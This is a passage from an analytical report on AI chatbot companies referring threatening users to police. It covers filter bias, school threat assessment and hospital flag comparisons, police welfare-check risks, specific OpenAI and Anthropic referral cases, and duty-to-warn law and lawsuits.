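| Total suspended | 26 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The biased ratings cause eight extra suspensions of Black students, but a researcher who compares students with the same rating will find no racial difference in suspension rates.

Florida schools suspended 27.0 percent of assessed Black students and 25.9 percent of assessed White students. Bias in the ratings should show up in these raw figures, so any such bias was probably small, unless something offset it.

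Biased reporting could make equal suspension rates misleading. If teachers report Black students for milder behavior, a fair team should end up with a lower suspension rate for the Black students reported to it than for the other students. Equal rates would then be a sign that the school was treating Black students more harshly for similar behavior.

To test the ratings, researchers could remove race and disability from case files and ask other assessors to rate the threats again. They could also compare how often students from different groups carried out threats with the same rating. If Black students carried out a smaller share of their "substantive" threats than other students did, teams may have been rating their threats too severely, although differences in protective action could also explain the gap.

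There is already some reason to doubt the threat ratings given to students with disabilities. Joshua Hendrix of RTI told the National Academies workshop that several studies found similar outcomes for special education students and their peers. Other studies, he said, found that teams were more likely to rate threats from special education students as serious, or that schools were more likely to suspend them.

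### The case against threat assessment

Disability advocates argue that official figures miss much of the harm. *K-12 Threat Assessment Processes* (2022), a critique from the National Disability Rights Network and allied groups, describes the typical assessment as a meeting between a police officer and one or two school staff, who tend to follow the officer's lead. A student with an IEP already has a team that knows the student and includes the parents. Federal law also limits when a school can remove a student for behavior caused by a disability. The critics say that threat assessment often bypasses both the team and these legal limits.

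In one example, a school told a tenth grader with a disability that he couldn't return until he had an evaluation, which his parent had to pay for. He missed almost a month of school. Because the school never formally suspended him, he had no right to appeal, and a count of suspensions would not include him. The state education department found that the district had broken state and federal disability law.

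In Florida, the odds of expulsion were about half as high for assessed students with IEPs as for other assessed students. This is encouraging, but the students' legal protections may explain it better than fair treatment by the teams, and the data might not include informal removals.

It is unclear how common these violations are. Disability Scoop's *Do Protocols For School Safety Infringe On Disability Rights?* reports that a review of Colorado complaints found at least four other cases since 2015 in which a district's threat decision appeared to violate disability law. Many parents never file a complaint, so this is a minimum.

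Searchlight New Mexico investigated the case of a 7-year-old autistic boy in Albuquerque who weighed about 50 pounds. When a teaching assistant took away the tablet he was playing on, he tried to jab her with pencils, bit another adult who tried to restrain him, and hit a teacher with a whiteboard, drawing blood. The next day, staff rated him a "high level threat". Their checklist described him as "extremely manipulative" and included the item "may appear superficially charming".

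The school had good reason to act because the boy had injured a teacher, who later testified that she had post-traumatic stress disorder. But the checklist led staff to interpret a distressed child's behavior as if he were a calculating adult. The school also hadn't finished its plan for handling such behavior, and his parents said nobody questioned them for the assessment. A plan for moving him from one activity to the next might have kept everyone safer than a threat rating did.

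Less obvious traits of autism can also make a student look dangerous. Frank Straub of Safe and Sound Schools told the National Academies workshop that autistic students may fixate on particular topics, think in black and white, and struggle to understand other people's perspectives. Threat assessors treat a growing fixation as a warning behavior, but a boy who talks about guns every day may simply be interested in them. Straub advised teams to treat autism as context, not as a cause of violence. Meghan Whittaker of the US Department of Education added that common warning signs, such as poor attendance and being bullied, are more frequent among children with disabilities in general.

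### The researchers' reply

Maeng mainly answers that an assessment often helps the student, since most assessed students in Florida received some kind of service. In the 2012 randomized trial in Virginia, both Black and White students were much less likely to be removed from school if their school used threat assessment. A team can also correct a biased report by finding that there was no threat.

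She adds that a higher assessment rate isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Some disabilities make it harder to control impulses or tolerate frustration, so students who have them may make more threats. The National Association of School Psychologists (NASP, 2021) accepts that stereotypes can lead a school to start an assessment when it shouldn't, but argues that a correctly run process can produce equal outcomes.

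The reply is fairly convincing for schools that follow CSTAG closely, but many of the critics' examples come from schools that don't. Albuquerque used its own forms and categories. In Conroe, Texas, the harm may have come from skipping the threat assessment process altogether. Texas Observer's *Students Pay as Texas School Districts Violate ‘Threat Assessment Law’* describes a Black 16-year-old who was entitled to special education services but never received them. After another student threatened to kill him, he wrote on Snapchat that the school would be shot up. Police found the threat "not viable", but the district had him arrested and expelled him.

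Lawyers from Texas Appleseed said the district had never conducted the threat assessment that state law required, though the district insisted it had. The group had supported that law as an alternative to prosecution. Earlier cases had worried the group, including one in which police arrested a 12-year-old with a disability for pretending to shoot imaginary creatures in an empty hallway. So some critics of threat assessment also want schools to use it, if they do it properly.

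Threat assessment may be difficult to do properly on a large scale. The Texas Observer estimated that only 10 percent of Texas school districts fully complied with the law. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, cites a survey of 121 California high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspension rates.

The argument that an assessment helps the student also holds only if the school offers help. If an AI company's system wrongly flags one group more often, that group is harmed more, without getting the benefits Maeng describes.

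### Flags on hospital patients

Hospitals have a similar racial gap. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 195,691 emergency patients. Staff had flagged 4.0 of every 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 of every 1,000 White patients. The ratio, about 1.7, is the same as for school assessments in Florida.

*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* comes closer to separating bias from behavior. It compared young people who came to a pediatric emergency department for mental health concerns and had similar scores on a tool for assessing aggression risk. Black patients still had higher odds of a high-risk flag. If staff had also scored Black patients too high, the comparison would understate the bias. But staff may have seen behavior that the score didn't capture.

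*Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Edwell, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 55,865 pediatric hospital encounters. Black children were flagged at higher rates than White children, particularly if they were under 8. Few children that young can seriously threaten an adult, and the researchers suggest that staff may be reacting to Black families as well as to the patients.

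### What software might misread

A chat filter has one advantage over a school or hospital because it scans everyone's messages, so it doesn't depend on a teacher or nurse to decide whom to report. But it may react differently to different ways of writing.

An AI filter can learn bias from people. Benjamin Fisher of the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned a National Academies workshop that companies may feed data on suspensions and school arrests into AI safety tools, which could then reproduce the racial gaps in those data. A filter trained on school threat reports would partly learn whom teachers tend to report. It could still score very well on a test that used the same reports as the correct answers.

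Some older systems were biased against African American English. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models were more likely to convict defendants who wrote in African American English. Neither study tested how well the models judge threats. The results are a good reason to test today's threat filters for the same bias, but they don't show that today's filters have it.

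Other groups could face similar errors. Someone writing in a second language may translate a joking exaggeration so literally that it no longer reads as a joke. A rapper's lyrics may describe a shooting in the first person. A model may also confuse roleplay with real intent, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the study of delusional chats.

An autistic user may ask about the same massacre every day for months out of an intense interest in history. OpenAI's plan to pause accounts after repeated signs of fixation on violence could affect such a user. A person with psychosis may write about fighting off imagined persecutors without intending to hurt anyone. But some people with psychosis do intend to attack, so a company shouldn't set its filter to ignore them. It has to find out whether the filter makes more mistakes about them than about other users.

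### Measuring bias without recording race or disability

Small differences in a filter's accuracy matter when a chatbot has many users. Suppose a filter clears 99.9 percent of harmless users who write in standard English and 99.8 percent of those who write in another dialect. It wrongly flags harmless users who write in the dialect twice as often, even though its accuracy for the two groups differs by only 0.1 percentage points.

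A company can test whether its filter flags some groups more than others without knowing anything about its users. It could ask speakers of several dialects, and people who write English as a second language, to express the same joke, complaint or threat in their own words, then compare how often the filter flags each version. The messages should be borderline, since the filter will correctly ignore nearly all ordinary messages. If it flagged 10 percent of the standard English versions and 15 percent of the others, about 700 messages of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Autistic people and people who have had psychosis could help write similar tests.

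Invented messages may differ from what people really write, so the company would also need to check real ones. It could sort a random sample of messages by language and dialect, without identifying the users, and measure what share of the harmless messages in each group the filter flags. The sample would need to be very large, because such flags are rare. Reviewers who know the dialect should decide which messages are harmless, because others may make the same mistakes as the filter, and the test would then miss the filter's bias.

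Dialect is a poor substitute for race, though, and a person's writing often gives no sign of a disability. To measure differences in flagging by race or disability, the company could invite flagged and unflagged users to answer a confidential survey run by outside researchers, who could match the answers to the flags and give the company only totals. People who had lost their accounts might be less willing to answer, so the researchers would have to report response rates separately for flagged and unflagged users.

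OpenAI should measure errors at every stage, from the filter to the human reviewer to the decision to ban or refer the user. The last stage will be the hardest to check. With only about 200 referrals a quarter, a group that makes up 10 percent of users would have to account for nearly 15 percent of referrals before the difference clearly stood out from chance. The company would therefore need to combine several quarters of referrals or look for the gap earlier in the process, where there are many more cases.

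## What happens when police are told?

A wrong referral might lead to ten awkward minutes with an officer or, at worst, to the person's death. The outcome depends heavily on what the responding officer already knows. A school police officer on a threat assessment team may have known the student for years and can ask a teacher what the message was about. A patrol officer at a stranger's door may know only that someone at that address wrote about killing people.

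### An officer on the team

Florida's school teams include a police officer, but Maeng found that police arrested students in only 0.7 percent of the 23,135 assessments in 2021–22. Students faced charges in 1.8 percent and went to juvenile detention in 0.1 percent. The figure for charges may be too high, since Kerere and colleagues counted far fewer.

We should expect few arrests because most of these students had made no serious threat, but arrests were uncommon after serious threats too. Even if every arrest followed a substantive threat, police arrested fewer than 4 percent of the students who made one. It is harder to explain why, after adjusting for the seriousness of the threat and other factors, girls were more likely than boys to face legal action, even though schools suspended boys more often.

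An officer on the team usually also works in the school all week. In *The Thin Blue Line in Schools*, Sorensen, Avila-Acosta and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of school police by comparing schools whose local police had narrowly won a federal grant to hire officers with schools whose police had narrowly missed one. The officers reduced some kinds of violence but did not prevent gun incidents. They also led to more suspensions, expulsions and arrests, and these increases were more than twice as large for Black students as for White students.

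The grant decisions were so close that the officers probably caused these differences. But the study covers school police in general, not their work on threat assessment teams. A team may restrain an officer by offering alternatives to arrest, or it may bring the officer cases that a principal would once have handled alone.

### A patrol at a stranger's door

When someone reports that a person may be in danger or dangerous, police often send a patrol to check on that person, which is called a welfare check. Most of these visits presumably end without incident, but officers sometimes kill the person they came to see. The Washington Post found 178 cases from 2019 to 2021 in which police shot and killed the person a caller had wanted them to help. The research group Mapping Police Violence counted 104 killings during mental health calls and welfare checks in 2022, about 9 percent of all killings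 by American police that year.

Nobody keeps a national count of these visits, so the risk of a death on any one visit is unknown. Suppose American police made a million visits a year and killed 100 people, or one for every 10,000 visits. At OpenAI's recent rate of about 800 referrals a year, one person would die roughly every 12 years. At 100,000 referrals, ten would die every year. The true risk per referral could be higher, because a report of a planned shooting is more alarming than the usual call, or lower, because many users live in countries where police rarely shoot anyone.

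What a dispatcher tells officers can affect whether they shoot. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), Paul Taylor put 306 officers through a firearms simulator in which a man suddenly pulled a phone from his pocket. Six percent of officers shot him when the dispatcher had said he seemed to be talking on a phone, compared with 62 percent when the dispatcher had said he seemed to have a gun. Officers may act differently in real encounters, but the difference in the simulator was very large. A referral based on a chat may well mention a gun that was described in the chat but does not exist.

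A false report to police has already led to an innocent person's death. In December 2017, a man in California told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding the rest of his family hostage. He gave the address of Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the call. An officer shot and killed Finch when he came to the door. An AI company would presumably report in good faith, but officers could still arrive with an equally mistaken idea of what was happening inside. A malicious person might also try to send police to someone's home by typing threats into that person's chatbot account.

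### Arrests in Tennessee

Tennessee police have arrested many students besides the 13-year-old girl who joked in a group chat. ProPublica reported that authorities in the state charged more than 500 students with threatening mass violence in the 2023–24 school year. The offense was a misdemeanor until July 2024, when the state made it a felony.

Tennessee has about a million public school students, so it charged about 5 in every 10,000. Florida's rate after threat assessments in 2021–22 was about 1.6 in every 10,000 students, even using the higher count of charges. The comparison is rough because Florida's figure leaves out any charges made without an assessment, and people in Tennessee were more anxious than usual after an attacker killed six people at a Nashville school in March 2023.

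Police made some of the arrests after they knew there was no weapon. ProPublica described a 13-year-old autistic boy in Chattanooga who told a teacher that the school would blow up if anyone looked in his backpack. The only thing of interest inside was a stuffed bunny, but police still arrested him. The teacher was right to report the remark, since the teacher couldn't have known what was in the bag. But once someone had looked, a CSTAG team would have tried to find out why he said it, which was probably to keep people from handling his bunny.

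Tennessee's expulsion law requires a school to assess whether a threat is valid, but prosecutors can bring a criminal charge without that finding. An AI company that reports a Tennessee teenager to police could start a criminal case over a statement that the school wouldn't consider a valid threat.

### Hospital instead of jail

Police who find someone in a mental health crisis may take them to a hospital, where a doctor decides whether to hold them against their will. This may do serious harm to people whose cases are borderline, even though it looks gentler than arrest.

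*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Some doctors there hospitalize people more readily than others, and the doctor who evaluates a person depends largely on who is on duty. The researchers could therefore compare similar people who happened to see stricter or more lenient doctors. A company could compare strict and lenient reviewers of flagged chats in a similar way.

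The results apply to people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would send home. In the three months after the evaluation, hospitalization nearly doubled their chance of being charged with a violent crime and more than doubled their chance of dying by suicide or overdose, though both outcomes were still uncommon. The study also found signs that hospitalization disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may help explain the harm. For example, someone who misses several shifts may lose their job and leave the hospital with another grievance.

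The study's results apply to borderline cases, people whom some doctors would admit and others wouldn't. It doesn't show that hospitals harm people whom every doctor would admit, who may include the most dangerous. It also covers only one county, and its mortality estimates are based on few deaths. But an AI company that lowers its threshold for referrals mostly adds borderline cases. If the Pittsburgh results hold elsewhere, reporting more of these people could cause some of the deaths and violence the company is trying to prevent.

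### What police can do that others can't

Police can also search a home with a warrant, arrest someone on the way to an attack and take away guns. The Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 plots against American schools that were foiled between 2006 and 2018. Most were discovered because the plotters had told someone, often a classmate, who then reported it. Some of the plotters would surely have changed their minds, so fewer than 67 attacks were prevented. But some had already collected weapons and chosen a date, and in such cases a chatbot company would have few good alternatives to calling the police.

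The best evidence on taking away guns concerns suicide. In more than 20 states, police can ask a judge for an extreme risk protection order, which temporarily bars a dangerous person from having guns. The judge doesn't have to find that the person committed a crime. Swanson and colleagues (2024) studied these orders in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington and estimated that they prevented one suicide for every 17 orders. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many of these people would otherwise have used a gun, but the reasoning is sound, since people survive most suicide attempts that don't involve guns.

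The evidence on mass shootings is much weaker. Zeoli and colleagues (2022) found that about 10 percent of 6,787 petitions for such orders in six states involved a threat to kill at least three people. Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 California cases in which police or others sought an order to prevent a mass shooting, and found no later shooting by any of the 21 people. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group.

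These orders suit chat referrals in one respect, because they deal with a dangerous person's guns without requiring an arrest. But a judge will want evidence, and what the person typed may be most of it. The order is also temporary, so the guns may later be returned, as police in Tumbler Ridge had done with the guns they took.

### From a tip to a visit

A company may send its report to a local police force or to a national agency such as the FBI. Staff there must judge whether the report describes an emergency and find out who and where the person is. An account name or email address may be enough. If not, police can trace the person's IP address to an internet provider and ask whose connection it was. They then pass the case to the force where the person lives, which can check for earlier calls to the home, registered guns and restraining orders before it sends anyone.

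The case can get lost at any of these steps. On January 5, 2018, a woman called the FBI's national tip line about a 19-year-old in Florida. She gave his name, described his guns and disturbing posts, and said she feared he would end up "getting into a school and just shooting the place up". The employee who took the call found an earlier tip about a YouTube comment, posted under the same name, whose writer said he would become "a professional school shooter". Agents had closed that tip because they couldn't identify the writer. The employee discussed the new tip with a supervisor, and they closed it too, without passing it to the FBI's Miami office. Forty days after the call, the young man killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland.

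The caller knew the person, so her tip was better than most chat referrals are likely to be. The two tips also supported each other, as repeat referrals to Prevent do. The FBI had enough information to send someone to talk to him, and it admitted that its staff had not followed procedure. The employee also worked on a line that received more than a million calls and online messages a year, very few of which concerned a future mass killer. Many weak reports from AI companies would make such mistakes more likely.

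American police already struggle to prioritize reports of online child exploitation. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) examines how they handle the millions of reports that internet companies send to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation. Officers said they couldn't investigate every report and often couldn't tell which were urgent. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect, and some concerned memes that people had shared as a joke or in outrage. A report that would lead police to a child in danger could look the same as one that would lead nowhere.

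Companies could make their referrals to police about possible violence more useful by including the user's exact words, the chatbot's replies and the dates, and by separating what the user claimed from what the company has checked. Officers could handle a visit very differently if they are told that a user has a rifle rather than that he wrote that he has one.

### Darren Zhou

The strongest public case for a referral concerns Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. In March 2026, he began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup. He described his ex-girlfriend's interests and the places she went. His messages turned into threats of rape and murder, and he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post, he planned to wait for her with flowers in the parking lot of her gym, and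 to shoot her and himself if she refused to take him back.

OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays reporting by USA Today. The company's software had flagged the chats, and staff had reviewed them. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. A deputy who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

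The police then visited the woman to check that she was safe, which OpenAI could not do. She told them that Zhou was volatile, jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared how he would react. He had kept contacting her from app-generated numbers, and she had saved screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages. Detectives compared these with the chats and arrested him about six days after the FBI passed on the records.

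This is fairly close to a proper threat assessment, because the target's account and the screenshots confirmed what the chats suggested. Police would have had reason to act on Zhou's messages to her even without the chats. However, Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer had an obvious reason to say this, but if it is true, officers who expected a heavily armed man would have been wrong.

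The records also left out ChatGPT's replies, so the deputy couldn't tell whether the chatbot had calmed Zhou or encouraged him. The chatbot's effect on him would matter for judging how the plan developed, but much less for deciding whether to protect the woman.

It is unclear how quickly the system worked. asiae.co.kr's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that in March he threatened to kill her by the end of the month. If so, his deadline had passed well before the sheriff's office saw the threat, and she survived because he didn't keep to it. If he wrote the threat in May, the police arrested him just in time.

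Prosecutors charged Zhou with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill, and using a phone to commit a felony. He faced up to 25 years in prison. On August 13, Zhou, who had lost his job, pleaded guilty to all three charges in a deal that kept him out of prison and left him without a felony conviction. The court gave him eight years' probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two. He may not contact the woman or have guns, and he must complete a psychological program. These terms resemble a threat management plan, except that he could go to prison for breaking them.

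### "A diary" and two jokes

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported users too. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Citing the San Francisco Standard, Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic banned the account and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. As of September 4, police had not arrested him and he faced no charges.

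Anthropic's spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended. The company had good reason to worry about a claim that involved a named target and a rifle. But if it thought an attack was imminent, more than three days was a long time to wait before telling police. If it didn't, staff had time to learn more first, and they may have done so.

Anthropic also refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy, according to Boguslaw's article on the case in the American Prospect. This protected some of the user's privacy but made it hard for police to judge whether he was joking. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told police he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". Officers who hear only a summary like that have to rely on the interpretation of the company, which in this case was also the target.

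Boguslaw sees the referral as part of a wider effort to monitor Anthropic's opponents. He cites a job posting that lists activism among the threats to investigate. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behavior over time, and some of the people it reported to police were already on its list. Tracking is sensible in principle, because a pattern of threats is better evidence than one message. But protest is legal, and a company that investigates both its critics and people who threaten it needs to keep the two apart. Boguslaw gives no example of Anthropic reporting a person merely for opposing it.

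The Florida case led to a much harsher result. Early one Saturday in September, a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed and reported them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary". She was due in court on November 2 on a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism.

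Reporting her was defensible, since she had named a target and then mentioned a new gun. Whether she committed a crime is a separate question. The Florida law covers threats that a person sends or posts in a way that lets someone else see them. Prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's staff saw hers, and she might reply that she had no idea anybody would. Writing privately makes it less likely that she meant to frighten anyone, though it doesn't make her harmless.

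In the most recent case, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, South Korea, disliked Claude's answers and threatened on November 24 to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that the police traced him by his IP address and went to his home on December 2, with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives. He said he had been annoyed and had cursed at the AI as a joke. Officers judged that there was no danger, though the authorities were still considering whether he had committed a crime.

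The police probably reached the right conclusion within one visit. But the visit came eight days after the threat, which would have been too late if the man had meant to act that week. It also took a good deal of police time, though he was about 9,000 kilometers from the building he had threatened. A reviewer who knew where he was could have given the distance some weight, although 김 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that he had also threatened to ship explosives.

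### Why these cases are not a sample

These four cases, with perhaps one clear success, two jokes and one still in doubt, are very weak evidence of how referrals usually turn out, because the public has heard about only a tiny share of them. Tom's Hardware counted the woman's arrest as at least the third such case since August, in a headline linked from Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals between July and September.

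The known cases are also unusual. An arrest creates records that reporters can find, and a sheriff may want publicity to deter others. If officers talk to someone for ten minutes and leave, the person has little reason to call a newspaper. Suppose police arrest 20 of 200 people whom a company refers, and the news covers half of the arrests but only 1 percent of the other cases. Readers would hear about 10 arrests and about 2 other cases, so more than 80 percent of the cases they heard about would be arrests, even though police arrested only 10 percent of the people referred.

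The two jokes became news because both men had threatened an AI company. Zhou's story was also more interesting because he had worked at Goldman Sachs. Threats by one ordinary person against another may be the most common kind and the least likely to appear in the press.

Even a complete list of arrests wouldn't show how many referrals were right. Police may arrest a harmless person over a joke, as in Tennessee, or fail to find evidence against a dangerous one. A better record would cover every referral and include what the company sent, how long each step took, what officers found, whether they used force, and what happened to the person over the next year. Police hold most of this information, so companies would need their help to collect it.

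## Does the prospect of being reported silence people, and should the law require reports?

The Florida woman who used Claude like a "diary" might have written nothing about a shooting if she had expected a sheriff's deputy to read it. Patients who tell a therapist about violent thoughts also risk being reported, because most American states require or allow therapists to act on a serious threat. The best-known study of those laws found that homicides increased where therapists were required to act, but its evidence that the laws caused the increase is weak. Nobody seems to have measured whether the risk of being reported makes people tell chatbots less.

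US federal law allows AI companies to report dangerous users but doesn't require it. A bill before Canada's Parliament would leave most of the question to a new regulator.

### The Tarasoff case

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, the clinicians tried to persuade Poddar to stay in therapy, notified the police and tried to have him committed. The police questioned him and let him go, and about two months later he killed Tarasoff.

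Her parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976 the court broadened this into a duty to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim", as *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* recounts. Depending on the case, a therapist could meet this duty by warning the victim, hospitalizing the patient or notifying the authorities.

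Tarasoff is an awkward precedent for a law requiring AI companies to call the police, because the clinicians in that case did call the police but failed to warn Tarasoff herself.

Other states responded differently. New Jersey's courts adopted a mandatory duty in 1979, according to Mondaq's *Tarasoff obsessive compulsive disorder and the duty to warn*. Oregon and Texas permit therapists to warn others but don't require it, and Coverys, an insurer, lists four states with no duty. Legal scholars disagree about the totals, mainly because some courts have hinted at a duty without imposing one. One count found 33 states with a mandatory duty, 11 that permitted a warning and 6 with neither, while another found 27, 9 and 13.

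In 1985, California narrowed its own rule so that therapists are liable only if a patient tells them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. That rule probably wouldn't cover Owen's message, because he never identifies "them".

### Did the duty to warn cost lives?

In a 1976 dissent, Justice William Clark predicted that the new duty would increase violence because people who needed treatment would avoid it or hold back. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tested this prediction with state homicide rates.

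Because states adopted their laws at different times and in different forms, the study could compare the change in a state's homicide rate after it adopted a law with the change in other states over the same period. It used a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between states and nationwide changes over time. Edwards found that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 percent. If the 0.4 is per 100,000 people, a state of 10 million would have had 40 more homicides a year.

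The main explanation is that some patients forgo treatment that would have kept them from becoming violent. Therapists may also avoid the most dangerous patients, according to the abstract of a 2010 draft quoted in the blog post *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010). If the post's headline is right, the draft's estimate was 9%, and it fell by almost half before publication.

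The study can't show that either explanation is correct, because homicide rates don't show who avoided therapy or what patients kept to themselves. Many states also passed their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides much more in some places than in others. A fixed-effects model can't fully control for that uneven rise. States may also have passed the laws in response to a local killing or rising violence. Because scholars disagree about which states have a mandatory duty, the result may depend on whose list a researcher uses.

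The size of the effect is hard to believe too. A 5 percent increase would mean the law caused about one in every 21 homicides in these states. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues have estimated that the extra violence linked to serious mental illness accounts for only about 4 percent of violence in the United States. Many violent people who might see a therapist have no serious mental illness, so the figure is possible, but it is very large for a law that affects only therapists and their patients.

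Edwards reports that the result held up in other versions of the model and in falsification tests, which look for effects where there shouldn't be any. That makes a statistical accident less likely, but it doesn't rule out the other problems. A national survey of therapists by Givelber, Bowers and Blitch, published in 1984, found no sign that the Tarasoff ruling had discouraged them from treating dangerous patients. But therapists may be reluctant to admit turning such patients away, and the survey couldn't reach people who never sought treatment. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of the homicide data. One would be well worth doing, because economists now have better methods for studying laws that states adopt at different times.

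### What people hold back

There is better evidence that people disclose less when they can't count on confidentiality. In a randomized trial published in 1997, Ford and colleagues had 562 high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or made no promise. Either promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39 to about 47 percent. After the promise of complete confidentiality, 72 percent said they would come back, compared with 62 percent after the promise with exceptions.

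So being honest about the exceptions put some students off, but most would still have returned. However, they were only imagining the visit, and presumably few of them were planning to hurt anyone.

Surveys about school monitoring software suggest a larger effect. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 58 percent of students agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts online because they knew someone was monitoring them. But students can easily agree with a statement like that, and some of what they hold back may be swearing. Many monitored students still write things that set off alerts, including about one in ten in Vancouver, Washington. Many of them probably forget about the software when they are upset.

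People change their behavior as well as their survey answers. Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism dropped suddenly in June 2013, when news broke of mass surveillance by the US government. Most of the readers who stayed away had presumably done nothing wrong, but researchers can't tell from page views whether any of them were dangerous.

Crisis lines face this problem because a suicidal caller may hang up if the counselor mentions the police. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied calls to the US suicide prevention line from people at imminent risk. Counselors persuaded the caller to cooperate in about three-quarters of the calls and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. A counselor can therefore often keep someone safe without force. But the study covers only people who called, so it can't measure how many others stayed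 silent for fear of a police visit. Trans Lifeline, a crisis line for transgender people, promises not to call emergency services without the caller's consent, partly to reach people with that fear.

An AI company could measure the effect on its own users fairly easily. It could show a random sample of them a plain notice that staff may report serious threats to the police, then compare how often users with and without the notice mention suicidal or violent thoughts. It should also check whether people who saw the notice used the chatbot less, since they might have moved to a competitor or to a model on their own computer, where no company can read the chats.

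Silence also has different consequences with a chatbot. A patient who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment, while a lonely person who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose some comfort and a suggestion to call a hotline. A would-be attacker who stops asking a chatbot for help may lose help with the attack, as the reports about Tumbler Ridge suggest. Fear of a referral could therefore prevent some violence, but it could also deter people who only need somebody to talk to.

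### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, limits when certain internet companies may disclose their users' messages. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind. One exception lets a company give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require the company to disclose them.

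The exception originally required "immediate" danger, but Congress removed that word in 2002. OpenAI's rule about "imminent" risk therefore seems narrower than the law requires, although an emergency that can't wait will often be imminent.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. It mainly protects messages that a company carries between people, or that it stores or processes only on the customer's behalf. A chatbot user is writing to the company's own software, so the company might count as the recipient, and a recipient can usually pass on what it receives. A company that trains models on its users' chats is also doing more than storing or processing them on their behalf.

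If the Act doesn't apply, the main limits on what a company can report may be its privacy policy and state law. If the Act does apply, its emergency exception covers only disclosures to government agencies. To show the messages to the person threatened, the company would need some other basis, such as consent through its terms of service. The Act would then make it easier to call the police than to warn the victim, which the clinicians in the Tarasoff case failed to do.

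### The lawsuits

American courts don't usually hold people responsible for failing to stop someone else's crime. The Tarasoff court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Several lawsuits now argue that OpenAI should have warned the police about a user.

*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting were filed in early September. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school are among those suing. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that an internal safety team recommended giving the shooter's chats to the police, and that company leaders vetoed this to protect OpenAI's reputation. The plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs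 officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police.

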